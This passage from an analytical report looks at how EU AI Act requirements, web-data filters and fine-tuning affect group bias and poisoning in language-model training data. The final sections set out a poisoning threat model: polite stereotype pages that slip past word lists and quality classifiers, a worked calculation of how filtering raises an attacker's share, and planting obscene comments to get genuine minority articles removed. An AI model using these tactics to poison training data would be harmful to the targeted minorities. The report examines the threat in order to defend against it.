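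Neither article mentions that removing poison can make data less representative. A provider that ran a filter like EPIc on a small dataset could cite it as a measure against poisoning under Article 15, while making the data worse by the standard of Article 10. Article 10 also has this conflict within it, because deleting hard examples may remove genuine minority data along with errors. The Act doesn't rank these requirements, and words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently" leave providers, standards bodies and regulators to decide the balance.

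The amendments replace a provision in Article 10 with a similar one, Article 4a, which lets providers process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Article 4a also extends this permission to other AI systems and models, under strict conditions. This could make it easier to lawfully obtain the group labels that RFC and FR-Train need. But the permission is for correcting bias, so it may not cover providers that want the labels only to search for poison. Providers must also delete the data once they have corrected the bias, so they might be unable to check whether a later filter harms the same group.

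Under the other change, the law will treat a high-risk system as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if the system also falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets the relevant conditions there. The provider must still comply with Article 10. To show that a poison filter is compatible with both articles, the provider could report how much clean data the filter removes from each group and how accurate the model is for that group afterwards, but neither article explicitly requires those figures.

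## Audits of web filters: what they keep and whom they remove

The filters that developers run on web-scale data are much cruder than defences like EPIc. Most are lists of banned words, or classifiers that flag toxic text or score a page's quality. Nobody designed them to stop poisoning, but they affect how much genuine text about each group remains in the training data to compete with planted text. Researchers have audited several of these filters on ordinary web data, with no attacker involved.

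### Bias in unpoisoned web data

Web data can bias a model without an attacker's help. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied C4, a public dataset of 365 million English web pages. They asked a model trained on it thousands of questions with no right answer, such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. The model tended to link Jewish people with favourable answers and Arab people with unfavourable ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from the *New York Times* and absent in those from Al Jazeera. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the text caused the model's bias.

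A larger dataset doesn't reliably reduce such bias. In 2024, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, audited 14 CLIP-type models trained on either 400 million or 2 billion captioned pictures from LAION. They used the Chicago Face Dataset, which has photographs of 597 people in identical grey T-shirts who had stated their own race and gender. For each face, the model picked the closest of eight captions: a photo of a human being, an animal, a gorilla, a chimpanzee, an orangutan, a thief, a criminal or a suspicious person. The table shows how often it picked "criminal" for men:

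| Men | Small model ViT-B-32: 400 million → 2 billion | Small model ViT-B-16: 400 million → 2 billion | Large model ViT-L-14: 400 million → 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 99% → 80% | 89% → 49% | 12% → 77% |
| Latino | 98% → 51% | 84% → 38% | 2% → 71% |
| White | 89% → 33% | 63% → 27% | 8% → 61% |
| Asian | 89% → 10% | 42% → 10% | 0% → 29% |

More training data made both small models less likely to label men "criminal" and the large model much more likely to. But for Black, Latino and white men, the large model's "criminal" labels mostly replaced "suspicious person", which became less common by about as much. The share of faces that the large model labelled "human being" rose by 50 percentage points for Asian men, but fell by 56 for white women, 41 for Latina women and 15 for Black women.

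These results can't show that weaker filtering caused the harm, because filtering and dataset size changed together. LAION's developers lowered the minimum CLIP similarity from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger dataset. Only three of the model designs were available with both dataset sizes, and the effect didn't go in the same direction for all three. Birhane and colleagues also warn that a different choice of labels or wording could reverse the findings. The racial gap within each model is more consistent. Among both men and women, all three designs chose "criminal" most often for Black faces, whichever dataset they were trained on.

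The source of the text also matters. Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, trained versions of BERT with 11 to 110 million parameters on Common Crawl text, Wikipedia or both, and had them complete sentences about 50 identity groups. The models trained on Common Crawl gave the most negative completions, such as "Muslim people are dangerous", and larger models were generally more negative. The Wikipedia models gave the least negative completions, but the larger ones linked occupations with "he" or "she" slightly more strongly, while in the Common Crawl models this link seemed to weaken with size. Replacing raw web text with moderated text may therefore reduce one bias and strengthen another. Training was very short, so the pattern may not hold in modern models.

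### Whom a word list removes

C4's developers discarded every page that contained any word on a list of "dirty, naughty, obscene" terms. The list began as a way to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. According to Dodge and colleagues' figures, the filter removed 30 million of 395 million pages (8%) but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

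Much of what the list removed wasn't pornography. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed pages into clusters, the mainly sexual clusters held 31% of the pages. Other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics. Of the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear on a removed page. In a small sample of removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sampled pages with these words were therefore the kind the list was meant to catch.

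To study dialects, the team used a classifier based on tweets and census data, which estimates whether a text resembles the English of mostly Black, Hispanic or white areas. The word list removed these shares of each kind:

| Dialect assigned by the classifier | Pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The 42% figure is a removal rate for a mixture of AAVE, music pages and spam. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers of AAVE read pages from C4 that the same classifier had labelled African American. Most contained no identifiable features of the dialect. The readers found such features in 45% of pages to which the classifier gave a probability of 50–60%, but in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the pages without such features were lists of search terms or of artists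 such as Lil Wayne.

The direction of the effect still seems right. Deas and colleagues also used software to look for 17 grammatical features of AAVE, such as the missing verb in "he running", and every feature was rarer after the word list was applied. The list changed which features were most common, so it may affect some speakers of the dialect more than others.

The newest audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), covers more groups. It tested C4's word list and three other filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, C4's list caught 77% of those about transgender people and 49% of those about cisgender people. It caught 61% of those about women and 47% of those about men. A list of slurs caught a slightly smaller share of the sentences about transgender people than of those about cisgender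 people.

These percentages show which filter caught the flagged sentences, not how likely a sentence was to be flagged. If the filters flagged very few sentences about a group, but nearly all of those contained sexual words, the word list's rate would be high even though little text about the group was removed. The audit's most extreme result, 99% for sentences about Central Americans, has the same limitation and might come from a few sites with similar pages.

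Two linguistics students then reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so the filters probably make fewer mistakes on typical text. Some mistakes are still plain, such as flagging a sentence about a drag queen in a drama who seemed to be based on the activist Sylvia Rivera.

### Whose writing scores well

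Quality classifiers remove far more text than word lists do. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, measured how many mentions of well-known people each of seven filters would remove from samples of Common Crawl. They grouped the people by gender and origin, with "post-colonial" covering formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. These are the results for five of the filters:

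| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| List of slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier based on pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

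Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harmful text systematically worsen the underrepresentation of women, but their counts suggest that the effect is tiny. Women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering and would make up 21.2% after C4's word list. The quality classifier based on Reddit links would raise their share to 24.7%, because it removes more mentions of men. Among Western women, the harm filters most often removed pornographic actors, so part of the gender gap comes from removing pornography. The study covers only people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database, so it provides little evidence about text by or about ordinary people.

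The best evidence of how filters treat ordinary writers comes from school newspapers. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested a reconstruction of the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3. The filter gives a page a higher score if it resembles Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit more than it resembles random web text. The researchers scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high schools and matched the schools with census data.

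Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. With the other factors held constant, a doubling of local home values added 1 percentage point to a school's average score, as did a 14-point increase in the urban share of the population. Together, the factors explained about 14% of the variation between schools. An article's topic mattered much more. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Longer articles also scored higher, and articles that used "I" or "you" scored lower.

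Newer filters may have similar effects. Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters, and 13 gave lower scores to web text that the dialect classifier labelled African American than to text it labelled white. But they counted text as African American if the classifier gave it a probability of at least 80%, and most of the C4 pages in that range did not contain the dialect. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the filters rightly scored prose above lists of search terms. A fairer test would use transcripts of real conversations in both dialects. Deas and colleagues did test transcripts of AAVE, but compared them only with rap lyrics and tweets. Of the 16 filters, 11 scored the transcripts highest.

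Outsiders can't calculate such rates for most commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers had become less open about filtering. Several of the reports, including those for Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, didn't mention filters for harmful content.

### Do cleaner pretraining data make fairer applications?

Even a perfect filter would do little for users if bias in applications came from something other than the pretraining data. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested how much of a model's pretraining bias survives fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa for two tasks, identifying people's occupations from online biographies and detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they altered the model's bias by adding random noise, by discarding the pretraining entirely,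 or, for the biographies, by applying SentDebias, which finds the direction in which the model's representations of words differ by gender and subtracts it.

These changes made little difference to the finished classifiers. However strongly the team applied SentDebias, the classifier correctly identified surgeons described as "he" about 1.3 times as often as surgeons described as "she". The fine-tuning data explained the gaps better. When an occupation's share of biographies using "she" was 10% higher, the classifier's success rate for women relative to men was 6.5% higher. A large reduction in the model's bias before fine-tuning changed that ratio by only 0.5%.

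However, another experiment by Steed and colleagues suggests that pretraining bias can persist. They deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term such as "gay" or "Muslim" from the toxicity data. The classifier with no pretraining then lost its original pattern of bias, but the pretrained one kept almost the same pattern (a correlation of 0.93). They suspect that the pretrained model had learned from the web that people often use "gay" as an insult. The comparison is imperfect because, even on the full data, the classifier was only 67% accurate without pretraining, compared with 94% with it.

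Fine-tuning can therefore be the main influence on a model's bias about a group if the fine-tuning data cover that group. Otherwise, bias from pretraining can remain. This puts small groups at particular risk, because a fine-tuning set may never mention them. If an attacker planted a stereotype about such a group in the pretraining data, later training data might contain nothing to counteract it.

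Steed and colleagues altered a finished model rather than its data. Ali and colleagues came closer to testing cleaner data by comparing BERT models trained on Common Crawl or Wikipedia, which they then fine-tuned to detect toxic sentences. With either source, larger models wrongly flagged fewer harmless sentences about identity groups, but "gay", "queer" and "homosexual" remained outliers. The test sentences used the same templates as the fine-tuning data, so the larger models may just have learned the templates better.

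Both studies concern classifiers trained for one narrow task. A chatbot writes about any subject a user raises, often one its fine-tuning data never covered, so bias from pretraining has more chances to appear. In Waight and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2, for instance, the slant from scripted news remained after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions.

Removing toxic text can also make a model worse at recognising toxicity. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite an experiment by Longpre and colleagues in which filtering toxic text out of pretraining data had this effect, although it also made the models' own writing less harmful. A model may struggle to identify insults if it has never read any. Some developers therefore keep such text. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, the team behind Llama 3 detected toxic content without removing it, and used the information later in training. This approach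 would also leave crude poison in the data, but the developer would know where it was.

### How the filters would treat planted text

An attacker could publish a calm, well-written article claiming that members of a small minority rarely repay loans. C4's word list would let the article through because it contains no obscene words, and a toxicity classifier might too because it insults nobody directly. All four filters in Stranisci and colleagues' audit passed a sentence claiming that Democrats were using asylum to bring in huge numbers of foreigners as part of a voter drive. All four also passed 2,948 sentences that one of the models developers use to screen chatbot conversations classified as toxic or demeaning.

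Quality classifiers could even favour a poisoned article, since it would resemble news or an encyclopedia entry, which they score highly. Gururangan and colleagues scored about 17,600 articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets and found no significant difference in scores between the two groups. Stranisci and Hardmeier's Wikipedia-based quality classifier kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful.

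The filters do offer some protection. A word list stops an attacker who writes slurs, and readers in the study by Deas and colleagues judged fewer pages stereotypical or inappropriate after filtering with C4's list. This is weak evidence, because their judgements about stereotypes agreed no more often than chance would predict. Filters can also reject a fluent page for reasons unrelated to bias, such as its length or the site that hosts it. None of these audits put planted text through a filter, so it is a reasonable inference, but one that still needs testing, that a polite stereotype would pass while genuine minority writing would not.

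If it is right, ordinary filtering strengthens an attack. In the earlier example, an attacker adds 20,000 pages to 100,000 genuine ones about a small ethnic group, making up 17% of the total. Suppose a word list removes 42% of the genuine pages, as it did for text labelled African American, and 6.2% of the attacker's, as it did for white-aligned text. The attacker's share of the remaining pages would then rise to 24%. This is close to an upper limit for this list, because much of the text about a group isn't in the group's own dialect. Publishers that block crawlers have a similar effect.

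An attacker could also use the word list to remove pages from the dataset. C4's developers discarded any page that contained a listed word, so a single obscene comment under a local newspaper's article about a minority might be enough to remove the article. Graf and colleagues found that text extraction often keeps comments, but nobody appears to have tried such an attack. A developer could prevent most of the damage by deleting only the sentence that contains the word.
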